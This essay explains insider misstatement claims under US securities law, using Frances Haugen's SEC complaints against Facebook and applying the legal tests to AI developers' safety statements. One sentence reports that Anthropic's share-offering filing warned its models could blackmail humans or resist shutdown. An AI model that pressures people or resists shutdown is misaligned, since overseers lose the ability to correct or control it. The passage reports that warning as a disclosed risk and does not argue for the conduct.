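# Insider claims that a company said one thing and knew another: from Facebook's whistleblower to AI companies

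## What a misstatement claim asserts and how it differs from a claim of harm

A misstatement claim is a claim that an organisation told an audience something that contradicted what it knew at the time. Anyone can make one, but the people best placed to do so are insiders, meaning current or former employees, executives or directors with first-hand access to internal information. They have seen the internal documents, messages, data and minutes that show what people in the organisation knew and when.

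The best-known recent case is Frances Haugen's. A data scientist, she joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of internal documents. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that contrasted the company's public statements with those documents. She revealed her identity in a television interview that October.

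Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, to protect investors and keep markets fair. The SEC says the laws behind its work require companies that sell securities to the public to tell the truth about their business and the risks of investing. The agency is not responsible for deciding whether a social network is good for teenagers or an AI model is safe to release.

The public heard two kinds of accusation from Haugen in the same week, and Hendrix (2021), in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, reported both. She told the Senate that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy". Her lawyers told the SEC that the company had made "material misrepresentations and omissions" to investors. Somebody could accept the first accusation and reject the second. Howard Fischer, a securities lawyer, came close to doing so in *Facebook whistleblower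 claims may not amount to securities fraud*, where he allowed that the conduct might be of great social concern but doubted that it was fraud. Just Security, a law and policy journal, was more sympathetic to Haugen but made the same distinction. It argued that the legal danger to Facebook came from a mismatch between what the company knew and what it said, and had little to do with the morality of putting "profits over people".

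### The four parts of the claim

A complete misstatement claim has four parts:

1. a statement, made to an audience at a given time;
2. what identified people in the organisation knew at that time;
3. a conflict between the two;
4. a reason the audience would have cared.

The first part of the claim, that the company said something, is easy to overlook. Companies keep quiet about a great deal, and American law mostly lets them. Langevoort (2019), in *Disasters and Disclosures*, examined the fraud suits that follow corporate catastrophes, where shareholders typically allege that managers hid a known risk. He found no clear-cut duty to disclose such risks. Courts look for active concealment, and a duty under fraud law arises only once the company has said enough to raise that kind of risk itself. An employee who proves only that her employer withheld an alarming test result has therefore not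 yet shown a misstatement.

The statement also has to be specific enough to be false. The SEC's case against the founder of Nate, a shopping start-up, is a very clear example. According to JD Supra's *SEC Enforcement Action in SDNY Highlights Risks for AI Companies*, the agency accused him of telling investors that Nate's software automated more than 90% of transactions, when human workers processed nearly all of them. That figure can be checked against a count of who did the work, whether or not the software injured anybody.

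Vague statements are harder to prove false. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit that investors brought in 2023 against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court let the investors pursue their claim over "Level 4" but dismissed the one over "fully driverless". An engineering standard defines Level 4, so a court can check whether a car meets the definition, but a reasonable investor would have taken "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat inside.

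A claim that a company knew its statement was false depends on who knew and when. JD Supra's *February Securities Litigation Brief* describes a ruling against what lawyers call "fraud by hindsight": executives are judged on what they knew when they spoke, however badly things went later. A chief executive may also contradict, in good faith, a study that only one team has seen, so the insider has to name who knew and, ideally, produce the message in which they were told. In securities fraud, this overlaps with a separate legal test, scienter, which requires that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless about the truth.

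Comparing a company's statement with an internal document often takes judgment, because the two have to be about the same thing, over the same period, measured in the same way. Just Security found one of Haugen's complaints hard to assess because executives and internal researchers had framed their figures differently.

The fourth part of a misstatement claim is why the audience would have cared, which lawyers call materiality. The answer depends on the audience. Investors care about money, and some care about more than that. "Some investors simply will not want to invest" in such a company, Haugen's lawyers argued in a later complaint about misinformation, which Gizmodo quoted. Fischer thought this sort of reasoning was speculative, because users might learn of the dangers, might then use Facebook less, and revenue might then fall. He has a point, and it applies beyond Facebook. A misstatement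 claim needs no proof of injury, but when the subject is a social harm with no price on it, showing materiality can still require a forecast.

### One internal study, three claims

A harm claim is a claim that a product or practice caused injury, and it requires proof of causation. A risk claim is a claim that harm is likely in the future, and it depends on a forecast. An insider can often use the same document to make a harm claim, a risk claim or a misstatement claim.

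Suppose a company rents out electric scooters. In March, its safety team reviews the accident reports and finds that riders break their wrists twice as often per mile on the new model as on the old one. In May, the chief executive tells investors, "We have no evidence that the new model is any less safe." An engineer who worked on the review resigns in June.

She might say that the new scooter breaks people's wrists. To support this claim of harm, she needs victims with medical records. Because people fall off every kind of scooter, she also needs a comparison group of old-model riders who match the new model's riders in age and experience and ride on similar streets. The March study is a start, but the rate could double without any fault in the scooter if the company sent the new model to hillier cities or made accidents easier to report in its app. Evidence of a mechanism, such as a front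 brake that locks, would greatly strengthen her claim. The chief executive's statements to investors are irrelevant to it, because a company can injure people without knowing it.

The argument over Instagram, which Facebook owned, shows that a survey alone falls short of establishing harm. Haugen's lawyers cited internal research in which some teenage girls said the app made their problems worse. Instagram answered, in a statement that CBS News printed, that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, girls who struggled with them said the app made things better rather than worse. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither shows how the same girls would have fared without Instagram.

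The engineer might instead predict that if the company puts another 50,000 of these scooters on the streets next spring, thousands more people will get hurt. To support that claim, she needs an injury rate, an estimate of how far people will ride, and some reason to think the rate will hold for new riders in new cities. She should also give a probability. Nobody can check the prediction before spring, or at all if the company quietly fixes the brake by then.

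Or she might say that the company told investors in May that it had no evidence, when it did. For this misstatement claim, she needs the transcript of the call and the study with its March date. She also needs something showing that the findings had reached the chief executive, such as his reply to the email containing them. Finally, she needs to show why investors would care, which is easy if the new model brings in half the revenue.

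Her claim does not require that any rider was injured, or even that the study was right. If the hills explain the study's whole result, "we have no evidence" was still false in May, because the study was evidence, even if weak. But if the chief executive had said "the new model is as safe as the old one" and the study was mistaken, his statement would have been true, though he had reason to doubt it, and her claim would be much weaker.

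Harm can also occur without a misstatement. If the chief executive had read the study aloud to investors, there would have been no misstatement, but people would still have broken their wrists.

The Cruise case involved both an injury and a misstatement about it. In October 2023, one of the company's cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Pao and colleagues recount that federal and state rules required the company to report what had happened, and that the full account reached the public only after California suspended its permit. The court compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found enough of a discrepancy to let the investors' suit proceed, though it did not find that Cruise had committed fraud. The investors could get that far without establishing who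 was to blame for the collision, whereas an injury suit would have had to start with that question.

### Why the form appeals to insiders at AI companies

The dangers that most worry many AI insiders have not happened. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control over AI systems that might end in human extinction. Insiders cannot make a harm claim about an extinction that has not happened, because there are no victims and no comparison group. They can still claim that there is a risk, as they do in the letter, but a reader who doubts the forecast has little to check it against.

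Statements and records, by contrast, already exist. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies also publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards that the results trigger. They have made promises about computing power for safety research, and their executives brief boards. An insider who has seen the test results can already compare them with what the company announced, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens.

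The law also gives employees a reason to say "we misled investors about the tests", which reports a possible offence, rather than "this model could be catastrophic", which reports a danger. Hilton and colleagues complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, writing that the most important existing protection for staff at the leading developers was a California statute that covered only reports of law-breaking. Even the federal bill they favoured would probably not protect someone who reported fears of highly speculative future harms. California's SB 53 has widened the protection somewhat since it took effect in January 2026.

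It matters whom the company misled, because investors have a much clearer legal right to the truth than the public does. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer whose evaluators find that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model anyway, with weak safeguards, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this would be unlawful, and doubtful that an employee who told the government would have any recourse if the company fired her.

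Haugen chose the SEC partly for practical reasons. Her lawyer, John Tye, told The Markup in *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) that he first advised her to go there. She hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial toward the company. Tye argued that a filing would trigger federal protection against retaliation and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act. For reasons like these, someone whose main concern is harm can end up arguing about what a company told its shareholders.

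A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful case may also receive 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. This incentive has weakened lately. The SEC awarded only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep drop, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise. Under its current leadership, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026, although it still lists AI among its priorities.

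A private company must tell the truth to the investors who fund it, as the Nate case shows, but a listed company addresses anyone who might buy a share. Some AI developers now have this wider audience. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had raised $75 billion in June. In its filing, Anthropic warned that its models could blackmail humans, resist shutdown or create "existential risks", according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). This warning makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger altogether, but it also gives insiders another statement to compare with the test results.

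New laws are also adding to companies' internal records. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, by default every three months. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous staff reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, warn that a plaintiff could use those summaries to argue that a company knew its public account of the risks was false. The summaries could be especially useful for proving the second part of a misstatement claim, which is what identified people knew and when.

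In principle, anyone with two dated records, one of what the company said and one of what it knew, could check a misstatement claim by comparing them. The insider has usually read both. The regulator, reporter or judge who has to decide whether to believe her usually starts with only one, and the company holds the other.

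## Haugen's complaints: Facebook's statements set against its own documents

Haugen's lawyers, who worked for the nonprofit law group Whistleblower Aid, used a common structure for her complaints to the SEC. They quoted something Facebook had said in public, set it beside a document Haugen had copied, and argued that investors would have wanted to know about the difference. The complaint about teenagers is only five pages long.

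The public statements came from SEC filings, testimony to Congress, online posts and media stories. Facebook's executives had made many of them to people other than investors, but the lawyers counted them all as statements to investors. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, seemed open to that view. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Chair Gary Gensler Comments on Facebook Whistleblower* reports that he refused to discuss Haugen's allegations but said that when executives of public companies mislead the public, it "can be a violation of securities laws".

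Facebook had faced a similar accusation before Haugen's complaints. The National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblower Petition Alleges that Facebook is Deceiving Shareholders and the Public* (2019) describes an anonymous petition to the SEC that complained about terrorist and hateful content on the site and accused the company of misleading its shareholders.

Three of the eight complaints from 2021 concern teenagers' mental health, special treatment for prominent accounts, and hate speech. The table covers the other five and the two that Whistleblower Aid filed in February 2022, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta. Its sources are Just Security and CBS News for the 2021 complaints, and *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* (Popovich, 2022) and Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower's New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags* for the 2022 complaints.

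| Subject | Facebook's public position | What the lawyers set against it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election and the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | It removed language and accounts that "incite or facilitate violence" | An estimate that it acted on as little as 1% of violent speech, and a test in which a new account that followed mainstream conservative pages got conspiracy recommendations after two days |
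| Ethnic violence abroad | It was "now taking the right corrective actions" after the genocide in Myanmar | Staff warnings that it had no software to detect much of the anti-Muslim content in Hindi and Bengali |
| Ranking of posts | A 2018 change put "friends and family at the core" | Research finding that the change helped outrage to spread, and a projection that undoing it would cut misinformation by 30 to 50% |
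| Human trafficking | It told investors nothing about domestic servitude on its platforms | An October 2019 investigation that found traffickers recruiting and exploiting people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Number of users | Extra accounts held by the same people made up about 5 to 10% of monthly users | Data on falling use among American teenagers, and on advertisers paying to reach accounts rather than people |
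| Climate change (2022) | Executives pledged on earnings calls to fight the "global crisis" | The lack of a clear policy on climate misinformation as late as 2021 |
| Covid-19 (2022) | Executives spoke of their efforts to remove harmful misinformation | A survey in which about one in three US users reported seeing misleading content about the virus and voting |

Facebook's statements conflict with its documents much more directly in some rows of the table than in others. A company can sincerely want to fight climate change and still have no policy on what its users post about it. The trafficking complaint is mostly about Facebook's silence, which American law often permits. The complaint about user numbers is closer to an ordinary securities case, because advertisers pay to reach users and investors value the company on its advertising revenue.

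### Teenagers and Instagram

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that he did not believe his platform harmed children. To counter this, Haugen's lawyers cited a presentation that Instagram's researchers had shared inside the company in November 2019. According to the complaint, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating issues such as anorexia worse. The lawyers also quoted a slide titled "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls."

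All three figures are based on fewer people than this wording suggests. *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms* (Marsden, 2021) puts the survey's size at 22,410 users in six countries, but most of them never answered the questions that produced the figures. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that Facebook published with added comments in September 2021, explains the procedure. Each person first answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had had a particular bad experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Anyone who said yes to at least one got a follow-up about one of those experiences. Only the follow-up asked whether Instagram had made things better, made them worse or had no impact.

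So the 13.5% is a share of the girls who had recently had thoughts of suicide or self-injury and were asked the follow-up about them. Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, gave the rest of the breakdown in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Of these girls, 38% said Instagram made things better and 49% said it had no impact, which leaves 13%. Eating issues appeared on the same slide, so the 17% is probably also a share of the girls who had that problem. Of the girls who had body image problems, 22% said Instagram made things better and 45.5% said it had no impact, which leaves roughly the "1 in 3" of the title.

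Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 girls (an invented figure) have had suicidal thoughts in the past month, and that 13 or 14 of those 100 say Instagram made the thoughts worse. That is 13.5% of the girls with suicidal thoughts but only about 1.4% of all the girls. Either percentage could alarm a parent, and the first may well be more useful to a doctor, but the complaint gave the percentage for girls with suicidal thoughts as if it applied to all girls.

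The groups were also small. Fewer than 200 people of any age answered the follow-up on suicide and self-injury, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the one on body image. Facebook did not choose the respondents at random, but even a random sample of 200 teenage girls would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way on the 13.5% figure.

A summary for securities lawyers, *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes* (Sherry, 2021), repeated the mistake by applying the percentages to teenage girls in general. The "1 in 3" wording, however, came from Instagram's own researchers.

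The press also reported a different 13% from the one in the complaint. In a separate survey of British and American teenagers, 13% of the British teenagers who had suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. In its notes on that survey, Facebook said that only 16 respondents, or about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, had reported suicidal thoughts that they felt began on the app.

Facebook also objected that the survey could not establish causation. In its notes, the company called the causal language in its own slide title "myopic". Marsden, a psychologist, agreed that the studies were opinion polls and provided no evidence about Instagram's actual effect on mental health.

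This is a good answer to anyone who uses the slides to prove harm, but a less complete answer to the misstatement claim, for the same reason as in the scooter example. Still, Zuckerberg had said what he believed, and he could have read the whole survey and honestly still believed it. The slide before the "1 in 3" one was titled "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse". The lawyers would have had to show that he knew of the research and privately drew a more negative conclusion from it.

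The complaint had a stronger argument about omission. It alleged "misstatements and omissions", and Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* reports that Facebook had generally not shared its research with the academics and lawmakers who asked for it. A legislator who heard Zuckerberg's answer had no way of learning that a minority of the most vulnerable girls blamed the app.

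The complaint gave three reasons why investors would care. Users would leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some shareholders would refuse to own the stock on ethical grounds. Other investors might avoid it for fear that regulators would restrict the business because of its effects on children. The third reason is persuasive only if regulation was near, which the survey could not show.

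### The accounts that got special treatment

Facebook said that its rules applied to everybody. Just Security quotes a company statement about content that broke them: "we remove that content regardless of who posted it". Zuckerberg told Congress that the ban on inciting violence had no exceptions, "including for politicians". When Snopes (2021) asked whether prominent figures got exceptions, the company replied that its standards applied to all users, even candidates for office.

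Facebook also ran a program called XCheck, or cross-check, for politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. It covered nearly a million accounts, pages and other entities. *Cross-checking Facebook* (Rochefort and Rogoff, 2021) quotes a confidential internal review in which Facebook's staff wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." They added that the people in the program "can violate our standards without any consequences". In one case, a prominent user posted revenge porn that drew 56 million views before Facebook took it down.

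Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, defended XCheck as an extra step that helped the company enforce its rules accurately on content that needed more understanding. Such a system would be reasonable, and even compatible with equal rules, if staff carried out the extra step. But according to an internal report cited in the complaint, they reviewed less than 10% of this content.

Of the three comparisons, this one needs the least interpretation from an outsider, because Facebook's employees had already compared the company's practice with its public statements and written that the two did not match. With the survey of girls' perceptions, an outsider has to judge whether the results contradict a chief executive's belief.

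The case for securities fraud still has gaps. A court would want to know whether Zuckerberg, or whoever prepared his testimony, had read the review before he spoke. Facebook had also publicly disclosed an exception for speech it considered newsworthy, so investors could not have believed that it always treated public figures and ordinary users identically. Financial harm is also hard to identify. An investor might care a lot that Facebook misdescribed its own rules, but many advertisers and users presumably wanted celebrities on the site. A legal scholar who had spent five years as an SEC enforcement attorney nonetheless argued in Entrepreneur that the documents, if genuine, might implicate both the company and Zuckerberg in securities fraud.

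### Hate speech and the 94%

Facebook reported that it acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and found about 95% of them proactively, meaning before any user reported them (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook offers up first ever estimate of hate speech prevalence*, 2020). Haugen's lawyers accused the company of boasting that it proactively removed more than 90% of the hate speech it identified, when its own staff estimated that it removed "as little as 3-5%" of hate speech.

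These numbers look as if one of them must be false, but they measure different things. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 400 of them, and its software had found 376 of the 400 before anyone complained. Users reported the other 24. Then:

- the proactive rate is 376 ÷ 400, or 94%;
- the removal rate is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%.

Both are true, and 9,600 hateful posts are still on the site.

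The proactive rate can rise while the site gets worse. If Facebook ignored user reports, it would remove only 376 posts, and its proactive rate would rise to 100%. If it hired more reviewers and removed another 400 posts that users had reported, it would take down twice as much hate speech as before, but the rate would fall to 47%. An investor can learn something from the rate about how far Facebook relies on its users to find the posts it removes, but nothing about how many posts it misses.

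Facebook accepted this in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021), where the vice president in charge of the work wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred a third number, prevalence, which is the share of content views that contain hate speech. It stood at 0.05%, or five views in 10,000, after falling by almost half over the previous three quarters.

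Prevalence can be low even if Facebook removes very little. If people viewed the 9,600 remaining posts 10,000 times, out of 20 million views of everything on the site, prevalence would be 0.05%. Rosen argued that prevalence was the fairest measure because removal was only one of Facebook's tools. When its software gave a post too low a probability of being hate speech to justify removal, the company could show it to fewer people instead. With a lower bar for removal, Facebook would have deleted more posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had received.

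Haugen's lawyers also alleged that Facebook chose to demote harmful content to avoid criticism for wrongful removals, and that it knew demotion to be "an ineffective response". The halving of prevalence that Rosen cited counts against their allegation, at least for hate speech and on average. But a site-wide average can hide places where the problem is worse, and one internal study in the complaints described the rate of action on hate speech in Afghanistan as "worryingly low".

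Whether the 94% figure misled anyone remains in dispute. Rochefort and Rogoff, who work on corporate transparency and were very critical of Facebook, conceded that its public and internal figures were "not technically contradictory", but saw in them a longstanding strategy of obscuring and omitting information. In legal terms, this would make the 94% figure a half-truth, a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

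Facebook can point out that it published its first estimate of hate speech prevalence in the same report as the 95% figure. AdExchanger's *Facebook used AI to identify 95% of the hate speech it removed* shows that Rosen was already saying in November 2020 that the real question was what the company had missed. A careful reader of the report would not have concluded that only 5% of hate speech remained on the platform.

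But many people do not read that carefully, and executives often gave the figure without the report. Just Security interpreted Zuckerberg's testimony to mean that Facebook removed some 94% of hate speech. The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, reported him as saying that Facebook removed more than 90% of the hate speech it found. The proactive rate measures neither of these things. If a law journal and a national newspaper could misunderstand the number, investors probably could too. In the example above, an investor who mistook 94% for the removal rate would think that 600 hateful posts had stayed up instead of 9,600.

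The complaint's best evidence here comes from a dispute with shareholders. Before the 2021 annual meeting, some of them proposed that Facebook evaluate its response to false and divisive content, which they said had damaged the brand. Facebook called the proposal unnecessary, and one of its reasons was the rate at which it proactively identified hate speech. It was giving investors that number as evidence that its efforts were working, on a question they had to decide. The lawyers could therefore explain why investors might have cared about the number without speculating about users leaving.

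The internal figure is also uncertain. One document put the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on at about 2%, and another put the share it deleted at less than 5%, which it called an "optimistic estimate". Both percentages depend on an estimate of the total amount of hate speech, and outsiders cannot tell from the published complaints how that total was estimated. These figures are all so far below 94% that the exact one hardly matters for the comparison, though it would matter to anyone judging how well Facebook was doing.

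### Why her lawyers went to the SEC

As Gizmodo observed, free-speech protections had largely shielded Facebook from serious consequences for what its users published, but they did not give it the same freedom to mislead investors. Haugen came to believe that the SEC was best placed to rein the company in.

The filing also gave her some legal protection for taking the documents. Tye told The Markup that under federal law, employers cannot stop anyone from communicating with the SEC or Congress, and that Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged this. The protection against retaliation applies even if the SEC never acts on a complaint.

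It was less certain how far this protection reached. Haugen had already left Facebook, and the law is mainly aimed at employers who fire or demote people. Tye expected courts to cover former employees, as they had under some other statutes. Epstein Becker Green's *Greg Keating Quoted in The Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen* reports that other lawyers found the point unclear, and that whistleblowers face greater legal exposure once they go public. Haugen had done so by sharing documents with The Wall Street Journal and appearing on television. In October 2021, Tye still worried that Facebook would bring a frivolous but ruinous lawsuit against her, although it had taken no legal action by then.

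Haugen's complaints could lead to a large payout. In 2019 Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million to settle claims that it failed to tell investors about the misuse of user data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A whistleblower's award on a penalty of that size would be between $10 million and $30 million. Whistleblower Aid had spent well over $250,000 on Haugen's case, including paying a team to redact the documents before they went to Congress.

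The SEC was also an attractive place to file because, as Just Security notes, it has discretion to share a whistleblower's information with the Justice Department, other federal and state agencies, and state attorneys general, any of whom might open their own case. Some of these could bring criminal charges, or enforce laws that protect consumers rather than shareholders. Haugen's lawyers could therefore frame her complaints around harm to investors and still hope to reach officials responsible for protecting the wider public.

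### What legal experts doubted in 2021

Several securities lawyers thought the complaints were an odd fit for the SEC. David Rosenfeld, a former senior enforcement official, told Fox Business that the agency would not traditionally look at claims like the one about teenagers, because it usually dealt with a company's current financial condition. He and Fischer both made an exception for the complaint about user numbers. Fischer was sceptical about the rest, but he told The New York Times that this was the strongest potential case he had seen from Haugen's lawyers.

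That complaint would interest investors because Facebook might have to refund advertisers, a risk they can understand without putting a price on social division. A Facebook employee had raised the problem internally. Suppose an advertiser buys a campaign aimed at a million accounts, with a guarantee to reach 90% of them. Facebook shows the advertisement to 900,000 accounts, but some people have more than one account, so only 800,000 people see it. The employee asked whether Facebook had kept its promise. It had reached enough accounts, but if the guarantee meant people, it was 100,000 short and the advertiser might want some money back.

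Facebook found in 2021 that existing users had created between 32% and 56% of a set of 5,000 new accounts. Its public estimate was that duplicates made up 5 to 10% of monthly users. Both figures could be right, because the first covers only new accounts and the second covers all active users.

For the other complaints, the experts mainly doubted that the SEC could prove falsity and intent. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) noted that the SEC would have to prove that statements were false or misleading, not merely unclear, and that the company had known it. Langevoort thought it would be hard to show that Facebook had misrepresented facts and had not "just framed it as opinion or puffery" (puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as fact). Fischer argued that Facebook had mostly claimed to be doing its best, and that a disagreement among staff about whether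 its best was adequate would not be fraud. He wanted internal messages that clearly admitted the public statements were deliberately false. The XCheck review comes close to this, but it does not establish that the people who made the statements meant to deceive.

Haugen said on television that she doubted anyone at Facebook was malevolent, and she blamed misaligned incentives instead. This made her more believable as a witness, but it also gave the defence some help, because an enforcement lawyer trying to prove intent would have had to explain the remark.

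Experts disagreed on whether the SEC would investigate. Marc Fagel, a former director of its San Francisco office, told Fox Business that with so much publicity there was "no way they are not looking at this". Jacob Frenkel, who had also spent years at the agency, told Lawfare that an investigation was unlikely. David Slovick, another former SEC lawyer, told Axios that if the agency brought charges, a settlement was the most likely result, since about 80% of its cases settle.

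Facebook said that its filings already gave investors extensive information about user engagement, duplicate accounts and safety, and that millions of documents could counter the ones Haugen had taken. The second point is a fair objection to any insider's evidence, because the insider decides what to copy and her lawyers decide what to quote. But only Facebook could substantiate it, and the company published very few of those documents. An SEC investigation could have forced Facebook to produce private communications and its executives to testify under oath, but the agency declined to say whether it had opened one.

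## What the law requires before a misstatement counts

Most securities-fraud cases in the United States rest on Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule from the 1940s. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading.

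The SEC can enforce the rule, the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations as crimes, and investors can sue for damages. All three must prove a false statement or half-truth, materiality and scienter. Investors must also prove that they relied on the statement and that it cost them money.

### What internal documents can prove

Suppose an AI developer has a policy that every model it releases must refuse at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. In March, a researcher sends a new model 1,000 such requests. It refuses 940, and she writes a memo about the result. In April, the chief executive tells investors, "The model passed all our safety tests." In June, the researcher takes her memo to the SEC.

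The memo is strong evidence that the statement was false, because 94% is below the company's own pass mark. But engineers may have retrained the model, and it may have passed a new test before the chief executive spoke in April. The researcher therefore needs the last result from before the statement, even if an earlier one was worse. If the chief executive had said only that the company "ran 1,000 cyberattack tests", that would have been literally true, but a court could still treat it as a half-truth because investors would assume that the results were acceptable.

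Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that judges should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its size. If the failed test meant a 5% chance that the developer would have to withdraw a model that earns $10 billion a year, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. That would matter a lot to investors if the company's revenue were $12 billion, and much less if it were $400 billion. Judges do not do this arithmetic, but a finance team might, and its spreadsheet would be excellent evidence, as would an email in which executives worried that the test result could cause a funding round to fail.

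Evidence can also be material without being statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had heard from doctors whose patients lost their sense of smell after using it. The company argued that it did not need to tell investors because there were too few cases to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously declined to make statistical significance a general requirement, but added that the mere existence of such reports would not always be enough. By this reasoning, the small samples in Instagram's survey would not automatically have made the results immaterial.

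Scienter is usually harder to prove. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness is not enough. Appeals courts accept recklessness, meaning roughly that the speaker ignored an obvious danger of misleading people. Like the scooter engineer, the researcher needs evidence that her findings reached the chief executive, such as the attendance list of a meeting where she presented them.

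Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), investors' complaint must contain facts that make an intent to deceive, or recklessness, at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. They normally must do this without the company's files, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 stops them from demanding documents while a judge considers whether to dismiss the suit. An insider's copies of those files can therefore decide whether a private suit survives.

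The SEC has an easier task because it can subpoena documents before it sues anyone. Under a different statute, it can also charge mere negligence in the offer or sale of securities, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). If the chief executive had merely failed to ask for the test results, the agency might still have a case about the April fundraising.

Private investors have to prove reliance and loss, but the SEC does not. For buyers of listed shares, *Basic* lets courts presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements, so that anyone who bought at that price relied on them indirectly. Investors in a private company cannot use this presumption. They have to show, for example, that they read the safety claim in the company's presentation and that it influenced them.

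To prove loss, investors must show that the fraud itself reduced the value of their shares. Suppose they paid $100 a share in April. The press publishes the memo in June, and the price drops to $90 on a day when other AI companies' shares fall by 4%. Roughly $4 of the drop would probably have happened anyway, which leaves $6 to attribute to the misstatement. Internal documents help little with this step. People who neither bought nor sold shares cannot sue under the rule, even if the company misled them.

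### Puffery and sincere opinions

A claim can fail because the company's words were too vague to be false. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), shareholders sued over the bank's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They pointed to the bank's statements about its integrity and its "highly disciplined" risk management. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, called these statements puffery and observed that almost every investment bank made similar ones. An AI developer's equivalent would be "Safety is at the heart of everything we do."

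The same page can contain both puffery and checkable facts. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes its structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. A court would probably regard that as puffery. A few lines later, Anthropic states that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. An insider with the trust's documents could check that claim.

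Sincere opinions get more protection than statements of fact, but they can still mislead. The leading case is *Omnicare* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015), which involved a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

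Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, reasoned that investors take an opinion to convey something about how the company reached it. If the real facts are different and the company withholds them, she wrote, "the opinion statement will mislead its audience" (quoted in the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*). Her example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

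But investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion. Kagan imagined a junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues approve of it. The company could leave out his doubts without misleading anyone, even if he turned out to be right. The Second Circuit similarly ruled for the drug company in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), which had expressed optimism about regulatory approval without mentioning that the regulator had repeatedly criticised the design of the company's trials.

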